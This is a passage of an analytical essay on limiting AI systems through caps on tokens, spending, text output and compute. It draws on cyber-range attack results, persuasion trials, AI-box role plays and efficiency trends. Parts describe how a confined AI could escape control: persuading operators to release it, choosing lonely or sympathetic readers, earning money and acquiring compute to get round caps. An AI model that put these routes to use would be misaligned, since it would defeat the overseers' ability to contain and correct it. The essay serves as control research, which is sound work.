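*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. A cap of $200 per attempt would have allowed at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes but fewer than half of GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-5.6 Sol failed with the budget it had, so a spending cap would not have changed its results.

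This is some of the best evidence so far on strategies that nobody foresaw. Experienced people designed and reviewed the network without knowing of a route through it, and two models found one. The result is not quite clean, because a setup error gave the models access to internal systems that they were not supposed to have at the start. But the error is useful for judging caps, because side channels arise when designers miscount connections, and these designers did so in a network they had built specifically to be secure.

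### The curve of capability against budget

A model's score at one budget can't show how it would do with a larger one, so AISI now plots success against tokens used. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

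AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the budget, so each doubling adds a little over 5 percentage points on average. Halving the budget from 50 million to 25 million tokens would lower the success rate only to about 25%, and lowering it to 5% would require a 96% cut. If the curve has this shape, a moderate cap on test-time compute gives little protection, and an operator who wants a large reduction in risk has to accept a drastic cut in what the system can do.

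Chance alone produces a curve much like this. Suppose an agent makes ten independent attempts at a task and keeps the best, while a rival of equal ability makes one. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the agent with ten attempts wins with probability 10/11, or 91%. On the Elo scale used in chess, that is a lead of 400 points. A hundred attempts would give a lead of 800 points, and every tenfold increase adds another 400.

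*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this figure of 400 points as a yardstick for agents that work continuously and can therefore learn from their mistakes. Every system tested kept improving as its budget rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. But the gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then shrank, until continuing an old session had no lasting advantage over starting new ones. A cap on tokens per session may therefore achieve little if the system can open unlimited sessions, so the operator also needs to cap total tokens across all sessions.

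Several short sessions are not always a good substitute for a long one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt on tests in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Splitting a fixed total among several attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks in which the agent gradually changes a working environment. A network attack is a task of the second kind, so limiting the length of each session should hamper an attack more than it hampers question-answering.

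McFadyen and colleagues also let agents submit answers repeatedly under two conditions. Agents learned after each submission whether they were right in one condition, and received only an acknowledgement in the other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated submission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On three of the other four tests, feedback made no statistically significant difference.

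This suggests that operators could limit what an agent can do, with little burden to themselves, by withholding confirmation of success. They can't always do so, because an agent attacking software can see whether it got in. But an agent trying to influence a distant reader may never find out whether its last message worked, so extra compute should help it less. AISI's researchers likewise suspect that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work.

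### Why the same cap holds newer models back more

AISI summarises much of its work on shorter cyber tasks as a time horizon. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon, at a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

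AISI's *More compute, more capability* repeats the calculation with larger budgets. At the mid-2026 frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. For one recent model a little behind the frontier, the same increase lengthens it from 40 minutes to 4 hours. The smaller budget therefore shortens the frontier horizon by about 12 hours and the other model's by 3 hours 20 minutes, but under that budget the frontier horizon is still about three times as long as the other model's.

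An older model often gets stuck early, and if it makes no progress after its first million tokens, a cap of 2.5 million doesn't change its result. The same cap stops a newer model that would still be making progress at 50 million tokens. The Decoder describes this pattern in AISI's plots for The Last Ones, where GPT-4o's curve flattens early and the newest models' curves climb steeply beyond 1 million tokens.

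These figures show that removing the cap would now release much more capability than it used to, but also that the system is more dangerous under the cap than its predecessors were. Whether an existing cap is still adequate depends on how dangerous the system is under it, not on how much capability the cap holds back.

Among models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted frontier trend was also about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million. Someone who tracks progress under a small budget and then deploys the system with a large one will therefore underestimate both how capable it is and how quickly its successors will improve.

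The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task takes a human only 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The fitted trend also understates what the strongest models can do. Mythos Preview solved all six of these long tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, a budget that still limited most other models. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap.

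### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can get more out of a fixed budget through greater reach, reliability or efficiency, which McFadyen and colleagues measured separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

Reach improved with newer models on all six collections of tasks analysed, including AISI's cyber tasks, and on several of them the improvement was concentrated in the harder tasks. Reliability improved on five. Efficiency improved on four, and showed no clear change in research-level mathematics or on Humanity's Last Exam. Developers have reported efficiency gains. OpenAI, for example, says that GPT-5.6 Sol outperforms earlier models with fewer tokens and at lower estimated cost. But newer models have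 more consistently gained new abilities than become more efficient at tasks earlier models could already do.

If newer models only used fewer tokens for the same tasks, an operator could estimate the reduction and tighten the cap by the same factor every year. New abilities are harder to offset, because when a model can do something its predecessor could not do with any budget, the operator can't use past token counts to work out how far to lower the cap.

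Progress is also uneven. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. Achieved harm can therefore fall for a particular route while it rises on average. Such declines do little to protect operators, because an attacker who can choose among routes needs only one that has become easier. Operators also can't infer from an old model's success or failure on a task how the next model will do on it.

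### Where token limits still bind

AISI reported in mid-2026 that no model had completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. The minimum may have fallen since. CAISI's July figures count completions within 100 million tokens and give no lower threshold. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy cost about $50, compared with a median of $168 for 73.1 million tokens. If the price per token was similar, that attempt used about 22 million tokens on a network that AISI considers harder. The two networks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a limit of 30 million tokens no longer looks safe against the best models.

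A more general reason to expect limits to bind is that long tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the length of 289 cyber and software tasks in human time with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one. The relationship was roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. This holds even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so some of the token use probably comes from the work itself and not from inefficient agents. AISI adds that individual tasks vary a good deal around the trend, and that the minimum number of tokens may change as models improve. In a test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

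The same formula gives a rough check on how much a shortage of tokens limits a model. If that were the only limit, a model with 20 times the token budget should handle tasks at least 20 times as long. AISI estimates that the frontier horizon grew only sevenfold. Most of the difference presumably reflects ability, since a model that makes a fatal mistake early can't fix it by continuing.

A tight token limit sacrifices little performance on tasks where scores level off early. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues gained only 0.3 points by raising the limit to 10 million. On a software test with a usual budget of about 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the budget also added 0.3 points. In research-level mathematics, however, ten times the usual budget added 11.7 points. An operator who raised a medical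 assistant's limit from 16,000 tokens per question to a million would add hardly any medical ability, but would give the assistant extra tokens that could be useful for something else.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress* found no plateau on The Last Ones, but later data show two. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, apparently because it was not capable enough to continue. The later version of Mythos Preview levelled off near the maximum, where few steps remained. A plateau can therefore result from the limits of either the model's ability or the test. It is reassuring about what the same model would do with a larger budget only if the model's ability is the limit.

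### Limits in money

When operators cap spending instead of tokens, how much an agent can do depends on the model's price. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models that anyone can download with models that companies don't release. An attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A budget of $85 would therefore pay for one attempt with Opus or 71 with V4-Pro.

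The cheaper model was also weaker on that network, and 71 attempts achieve no more than one if they all stall at the same point. But on AISI's shorter tasks, V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. For that kind of work, the same budget bought about 45 times as much after five months. Part of the difference comes from how companies set their prices, but an attacker with a limited budget benefits either way.

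The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the earlier study, proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and one in five works, each success costs $50. As the budget per attempt rises, the cost per success first falls, because very short attempts almost never succeed, and later rises, because money is wasted on continuing attempts that have become hopeless. Capping the budget well below the level where cost per success is lowest makes each success more expensive but doesn't rule success out.

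In December 2025, Anthropic applied a similar measure to smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. Its researchers worked only in simulation. They found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit had fallen by about 70% over four generations of Claude models, so the same budget bought about 3.4 times as many successes. They also had GPT-5 examine 2,849 recently created contracts. It found two previously unknown flaws, together worth $3,694 in simulated revenue, at a cost of $3,476, or $1,738 per flaw.

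The profit was tiny, but a system that earns more than it spends can pay for its next attempt. A cap on its starting money limits how fast it can grow, but not how much it can spend in total. The operator would also have to stop it from spending what it earns.

Some tests let an agent keep its earnings. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, each model receives $500 and runs a vending-machine business. In the second version, released in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro finished a simulated year with an average of about $5,500, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished with about $570. Both models had the same starting money, suppliers and customers, so the tenfold difference came from how they used the money.

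Results from live markets have been less orderly. In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22%, while GPT-5, which was stronger on most general tests, lost more than 60%. One short contest with borrowed money depends heavily on luck, so it is poor evidence about which model trades best. The result does fit Barak and Edelman's view that intelligence helps less where outcomes are chaotic. The Vending-Bench result fits that view less well, since running a business for a year also requires planning, although a simulated year is more predictable than a real one.

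### When a large budget was not enough

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) measured how much agents gained from extra tokens when training another AI model to improve it. When the target was a test of school mathematics, agents made about 90% of their gains in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million or so tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder targets, agents used extra tokens to refine their initial strategy rather than switching to a better one.

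If this holds generally, a cap on test-time compute does little to stop a model that already has a good strategy. A model without one would also gain little from a large compute budget. This fits the earlier point that the harm ceiling hardly depends on test-time compute.

Such failures don't establish a lasting limit. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but its successors solved it every time. A model that fails despite an ample budget lacks the necessary ability, which a newer model may have.

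### What these tests leave out

Nobody was defending the simulated networks. The Last Ones has no defensive software and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. Zero Energy ran automated protection but had no team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. In a real company, GPT-6.2 Astra would have had to go unnoticed for a median of 15 hours or work faster than the people responding. Limits on time and action bandwidth are largely meant to give defenders a chance to respond, so tests without defenders can't show how much those limits help. Mathur quotes AISI's view that real attackers would also have to get into the network first.

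In other respects the tests probably understate what the models can do. AISI called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might improve them. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

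The scores also count steps and solved tasks, while H(s, B) refers to expected harm, which need not rise with them. Nearly all of an attack's damage may come when a model gets from step 31 to step 32, even if getting from step 5 to step 10 added none. The average scores could therefore show steady, moderate progress right up until the harm became serious.

Testers also enforced the budgets from outside and asked the agents to attack a network, not to obtain more tokens. A system with harmful aims might use its first success to get more computing power. These results measure what agents do within a cap but provide very little evidence about how well the cap would withstand an agent trying to remove it.

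Human experts can do most of the tasks, since AISI measures their length in human hours. The tasks can show a model catching up with experts, or working faster and more cheaply than they do, but can show little about abilities that no person has. Zero Energy goes somewhat further, because its designers knew of no way to complete it. They still chose its goal and built its environment, which had no real users, so the models could not make progress by persuading an employee to help.

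## Persuasion trials: how much a text channel can do

A system that can only write text can still use its readers as actuators, since they can run a program, order a chemical or plug in a cable on its behalf. The bit-counting bound guarantees nothing for ordinary text, so only experiments can show how much influence a system can gain with a given number of words and minutes, and how much more a better model can gain within the same limits.

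### The AI-box role plays

The earliest tests were games. In 2002, Yudkowsky played the part of a confined AI in a private text chat with a "gatekeeper", someone who doubted that any AI could talk them into releasing it. Each chat lasted at least two hours. The gatekeeper would receive $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for not releasing him, but both let him out. He later played three more games for much larger stakes, winning the first and losing the next two.

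The players agreed to reveal only the result, so nobody else knows which arguments worked. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because people who read a transcript could insist that they would have resisted. Five games with one persuader are too few to estimate a success rate, and the first two gatekeepers gave up only a few dollars and released no real AI. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other people have played since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another game in which the gatekeeper released the AI, but people who choose to report a surprising game are not a fair sample.

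The rules excluded most of the limits a careful operator would use. The gatekeeper had to keep talking until time ran out, couldn't consult anyone else and alone decided whether to release the AI. Other rules handicapped the AI player, who couldn't offer real money and didn't win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a dangerous blueprint, even though that might be all a real system needs.

### What makes a model more persuasive

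Randomised trials provide much better evidence, though mostly about political opinions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average condition shifted opinion by 9.4 points. The trial also separated several possible sources of persuasiveness:

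| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, about the same size but trained differently | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the reader | 0.4 |
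| A conversation instead of a single 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

Persuasiveness rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each extra point took about four times as much compute. If this trend continued, doubling the average effect through scale alone would take almost a million times as much. Open models that all received the same conversational training showed no plateau. Among commercial models, whose developers train them differently, the estimated gain from scale was only 0.3 points, with a margin of error wide enough to fit either a plateau or continued growth.

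A cap on training compute would do little to limit persuasion. Choosing among replies raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which made the model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o trained with roughly 50 times as much compute.

Training compute is only a rough measure of ability, so it also helps to compare generations of models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested leading models on 19,145 people in two rounds, in August and November 2025. In the first round, chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, Claude's effect rose between rounds from 15.9 points with Sonnet 4 to 16.7 with Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's rose from 11.7 with GPT-4.1 to 14.5 with GPT-5, and Google's fell slightly.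 Grok 4, tested in both rounds, dropped from 12.7 to 10.7. In the second round, the chatbots also argued the opposite side of each issue, so differences of two or three points may have nothing to do with the models.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. That fits the comparison with an older model, which had done no better than campaign advertisements, but persuasiveness changed little between their own two rounds. They also found that telling models to use facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11.

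In the larger trial, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. A fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the later version of GPT-4o, it rated 78% of claims as accurate with other prompts but only 62% when the model was told to use facts and evidence. In the most persuasive settings, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. Telling one model to fabricate information produced more false claims without making it more persuasive, so the falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

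The evidence conflicts on whether personal data makes a model more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would move towards its position were 81.7% higher than in a debate between two people. Without that information, they were 21.3% higher, which could easily be chance. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), the version published in 2025 had 900 participants, and GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when the two sides were not equally persuasive. But personal data never added more than one point in the much larger political trial. A few facts about a stranger probably help a little, but that is poor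 evidence of what a system could do after reading one person's messages for months.

### Equal words and equal time

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a cap on a text channel. AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions. After 43 of these debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

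The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points.

This is good evidence that caps on length and speed reduce persuasion, but most of the effect remained. The caps cut words per message by about 80% but the shift in opinion by only about 30%, from roughly 14 points to just under 10. The AI also made far fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across people and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. Readers could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

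It is less clear whether a text channel's cap erodes, that is, whether a better model would achieve more under it. The published percentages from the 2025 trial imply that 200-word messages by GPT-4o shifted opinion by about 7.2 points and those by GPT-4.5 by about 6.9, although GPT-4.5 had used an estimated five times as much training compute. The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that scale adds little when message length is fixed.

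The capped persuaders were ordinary models instructed to be brief. A model trained to persuade in 50 words might do considerably better, just as chess engines became much stronger at odds when volunteers trained them for the handicap.

### From opinions to actions

Whether an AI can persuade a reader to break a rule matters more to an operator than whether it can change the reader's opinion of the minimum wage. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did after conversations averaging seven minutes. In two experiments with 14,779 people, AI increased the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. In the first, it also raised the average donation by 8 pence.

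The conditions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Instructing the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. Caps on length seem to weaken persuasion by reducing the number of claims. But if claims do little to make people act, a short message may be nearly as effective as a long one at getting people to act.

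In a further experiment in the trial with debaters, people received a £1 bonus and were invited to donate some of it to charity. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with caps on how much and how fast the AI could write.

Each of these actions took the reader a few minutes or cost less than a few pounds. Helping a confined system escape is a much more serious act, for which an operator could lose a job or go to prison. The petition experiments also found that AI mostly moved people to act when they already supported the cause. An operator who already believed that the system deserved more freedom would resemble those supporters, while a loyal operator would resemble an opponent of the cause. Whoever chooses the people who read the system's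 output therefore has some reason to consider their sympathies.

An AI may influence decisions at work without making any dramatic request. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate a programme for farmers. They made four technical choices, each between two defensible options, and a coin toss determined which option the agent favoured. Analysts who already had a view changed it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. Most of them used the agent's arguments in their own explanations, but only 15% acknowledged it.

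Both options were reasonable, so the analysts gave up little by changing sides, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences. The agents had less effect on the final recommendation. When the agent argued for expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it argued against. The researchers attribute this smaller effect partly to a threshold for success that the analysts could apply to their results. Operators might similarly decide in advance what would justify an action, although a system that influenced earlier technical choices could still affect whether the results met that standard.

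A system with money could also pay its readers. The AI-box rules prohibited real payments, so the trials can't show how much a system could do with both a text channel and money.

### Trust built over time

Most trials test a single conversation between strangers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a seven-day study in which participants did not know that one of their chat partners was an AI. They trusted the AI more than the human partner, and 46% did what the AI asked, compared with 18% who did what the human asked. An operator would work with a system for months, much longer than a week. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed 770 Italians through four waves of persuasive conversations, but such data are rare.

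Using an AI assistant doesn't reliably teach people whether to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a reliable assistant 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the always-wrong assistant 48% of the time.

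Checking a system's answers therefore protects people from a system that is consistently wrong, but a system could answer correctly and wait to mislead them until the answer mattered. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the assistant gave four correct answers and then, for 24 participants, argued for a false one. Their confidence moved about 46 points towards the false answer. The sample was small, and these participants had been unsure about the last question, but operators also consult a system mainly when they are unsure.

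Persuasion fades, but a rule that operators must wait a few days before acting would probably leave most of the influence in place. In the 2025 trial, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 trial, the effect of AI on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half. Nobody has established whether frequent conversations would renew the effect or add to it.

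Deleting the system's memory between conversations would stop it from using what it had learned about a reader in later ones. Personal data had only a small effect in the political trial, which suggests that deleting memory would help modestly, but these trials did not compare systems with and without memory over a long period. The reader would also still remember the earlier conversations, which would affect how much they trust the system. Replacing the readers regularly would prevent this, but it would also remove people who know the system well.

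### How many people read the output

An average effect can hide very different reactions. A shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in ten moved a hundred. For a harm that needs only one accomplice, the most susceptible reader matters more than the average one. If each reader independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing to a harmful request, the chance that at least one agrees is

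1 − (1 − 0.001)^n,

where n is the number of readers. This comes to about 1% for ten readers and 63% for a thousand. A system that can choose whom to write to would do better still, by looking for people who are lonely, greedy or already sympathetic. The case for limiting the number of readers rests mainly on this arithmetic, because no trial has measured how rare the most susceptible people are, or how much more a better model could get them to do.

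Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence in the real world. The trials paid participants for their attention, and most people would not spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot about tax. This is reassuring about mass persuasion, but not about the persuasion of a system's operators, because they are also paid to read its output.

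Operators could require two people to approve any action the system requests. If each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing, both would agree one time in a million. But two colleagues who read the same argument and talk to each other are not independent, and one might persuade the other. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee of gatekeepers in 2002, but the trials since then have tested people one at a time.

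## The record of what a fixed amount of compute can buy

Compute is attractive to cap because people can count it much more exactly than they can predict how persuasive a page of text will be. The main difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation.

### Training a model and running it

A cap on training compute limits what a model can learn to do, while a cap on the compute used to run it limits how fast it works and how many copies can work at once. Suppose a model needs 10^12 operations to write one token, and its operators allow it 10^15 operations a second. It can then write 1,000 tokens a second, perhaps as 20 copies that each write 50. If the operators halve the allowance, they can run ten copies at full speed or all 20 at half speed, but each copy retains everything the model learned in training.

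What a model learned in training can represent far more computation than the cap would allow. If training took 10^26 operations, the hardware in this example would need about 3,200 years to do that many. A model that learned in training how to exploit a common software flaw can write out the attack in a few seconds. The cap does more to limit work the model hasn't already done, such as a long search for a new flaw.

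In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) look for limits that would keep a general AI system no more capable than a person. They use Bostrom's distinction between a mind that does what a human mind does but faster, a large group of lesser minds that together outperform any existing mind, and a mind that is at least as fast as ours and vastly smarter. A cap on the compute a system runs on restrains the first two, but a machine that works no faster than a person could still think much better.

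Limiting a machine to the brain's operations per second wouldn't guarantee that it stays within human ability. Bostrom estimated that the brain performs at most 10^17 operations a second, and an operator could hold a machine below that. But Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and nothing guarantees that it does them efficiently. A phone can beat the best human chess players with far fewer than 10^17 operations a second.

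Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore also propose a cap on storage, to limit what a machine knows. They consider more than 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the machine could then keep roughly the whole text of English Wikipedia. Ten gigabytes is still generous, since it can hold a language model with 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, at four bits each. They accept that a machine under such heavy limits might not be generally intelligent at all, and that their design offers no way to build a safe superintelligence.

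### How quickly the same compute buys more

A cap on training compute has a different weakness, which is that the ability it permits rises over time. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the results of many tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If the yearly factor is g, a cap of C operations buys after t years what

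C × g^t

operations bought at the start. At sixfold a year, a fixed cap buys after three years what 216 times as much compute bought at the start. A regulator who wanted to hold capability constant would have to halve the cap every four or five months, and after three years it would be less than half a percent of its original size.

Because the gains compound, small errors in the rate matter a great deal. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given level of image-recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, the compute allowed under a cap would become about 16 times as effective in three years, instead of 216 times.

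Evidence from the developers suggests the gains have been large. Until 2025, each main GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the trend, but according to the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

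Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He also says that outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models used. If they overestimated it more for recent models than for older ones, they also underestimated the gains in efficiency.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a different kind of record, the pretraining loss of several models on the company's own computer code. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37% and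 the later model gave it 47%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed these data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training grows, would have suggested a slowdown.

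This does not mean that efficiency is now improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when developers spend more compute. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in both research and compute. The estimate is also imprecise. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives METR's range as four to ten times and notes that measures of capability did not accelerate as much. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though the blogger thezvi doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

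Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's records also show almost identical losses for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index.

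### What could change the rate

The rate could rise because AI systems increasingly do the research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out extra computing power as the cause and estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own AI. Outsiders can't check this estimate well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it.

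METR measured overall improvement, not algorithmic efficiency alone. But if efficiency also began to advance two years' worth every year, the yearly factor would rise from 6 to 36. After three years at that rate, a fixed amount of compute could do what took about 47,000 times as much at the start. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics.

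The cap itself might slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it, because many new methods help mainly in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If a treaty kept every run small, developers would lose much of the benefit of such methods, and the cap would erode more slowly than past progress suggests. Researchers also need compute to find and test new methods. A limit on a company's total compute would restrict those experiments, but a limit on its largest run would still allow thousands of smaller ones.

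Gains of sixfold a year can't continue forever, because after 30 years a model that first took 10^25 operations to train would take only about 45. But even if progress stopped after ten years, a developer under a fixed compute cap could by then train a model that would have needed 60 million times as much compute at the start.

Regulators may not recognise a slowdown from the loss curve either. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss can't reach zero, but nobody knows its minimum. OpenAI expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach that minimum, while each small reduction corresponds to a larger gain in intelligence.

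### Problems that might be hard for any intelligence

A compute cap seems able to stop an agent of any ability from breaking encryption. Keys are commonly 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. A computer that tried 10^20 keys a second would need about 100 billion years to try them all.

That figure applies only to trying every key, and nobody has proved that a much faster method doesn't exist. Almost all useful limits of this kind are conjectures. The most famous open question in the field is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but as of December 2026 nobody had proved it.

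Even if someone proved that some problems have no fast general method as they grow larger, a particular cipher with a particular key length could still be weak. The proof would protect less still against harmful planning, because an agent rarely needs the best possible plan.

In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two other conjectures. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. The first conjecture concerns the 3SUM problem, which is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. An obvious method takes time proportional to roughly n^2 for a list of n numbers, and many researchers assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between every pair of n places in a network, for which the standard exponent is 3.

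The practical effect is tiny. The new exponent for 3SUM is 1.9992, so for a list of a billion numbers the running time falls by a factor of

(10^9)^0.0008 ≈ 1.017,

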